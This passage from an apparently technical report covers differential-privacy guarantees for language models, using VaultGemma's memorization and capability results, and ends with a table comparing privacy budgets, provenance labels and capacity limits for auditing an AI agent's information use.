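As with a database, the guarantee depends on the protected unit, which here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. For seven copies of one sequence, the combined ε could be 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 1.2 million, compared with 7.4 for a single copy. In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence but can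 generally provide one that appears in many. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when the developer can tell whose data it is. A company training on its own customers' emails could usually tell.

VaultGemma's developers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested it on about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained without differential privacy. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which offers little protection to repeated text, but it means an auditor should not read "ε ≤ 2" as a limit on everything the model has learned.

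Private training also made the model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on a test of trivia questions, while the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B scored 40%. VaultGemma's developers compare its overall performance to non-private models from about five years earlier, so it would probably be too weak to run the customer service agent.

A company could start with an ordinary model and use private training only for its own emails. The ledger could then record that training with its own ε, but it would not cover the original training. If the company generated artificial emails from the real ones and trained the agent on those, the ledger would still need an entry. Mitchell and colleagues recovered some canaries from artificial emails alone, although this was harder than with access to the model that had produced them.

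### Comparing the three measures

All three measures depend on complete mediation and a working trusted computing base. Any totals would be unreliable if agents that share information had separate accounts. The measures differ in what else an auditor must trust and in what their results mean. None of them measures how much information is worth to the agent, because doing so requires a gain function.

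| Question | Privacy budget | Labels | Capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an upper bound? | Yes, on the effect of using one protected record, except with probability δ | Not on an amount; a sound system lists every source that may have contributed | Yes, on the average growth in the chance of guessing any secret |
| What does it count? | Privacy loss from all answers ever received | Sources of the data in the context or notes now | Possible answers, including failures and delays, over all questions ever asked |
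| Who must be trusted? | Whoever chooses the protected unit, calculates sensitivities and generates the noise | Whoever labels the sources, writes the tracking code and approves exceptions | Whoever identifies all the outcomes the agent can tell apart |
| Does it track usefulness? | No; it limits only the factor by which one record can raise an expected gain | No; one bit and a whole file can have the same label | No; it limits only the factor by which all the answers can raise an expected gain |
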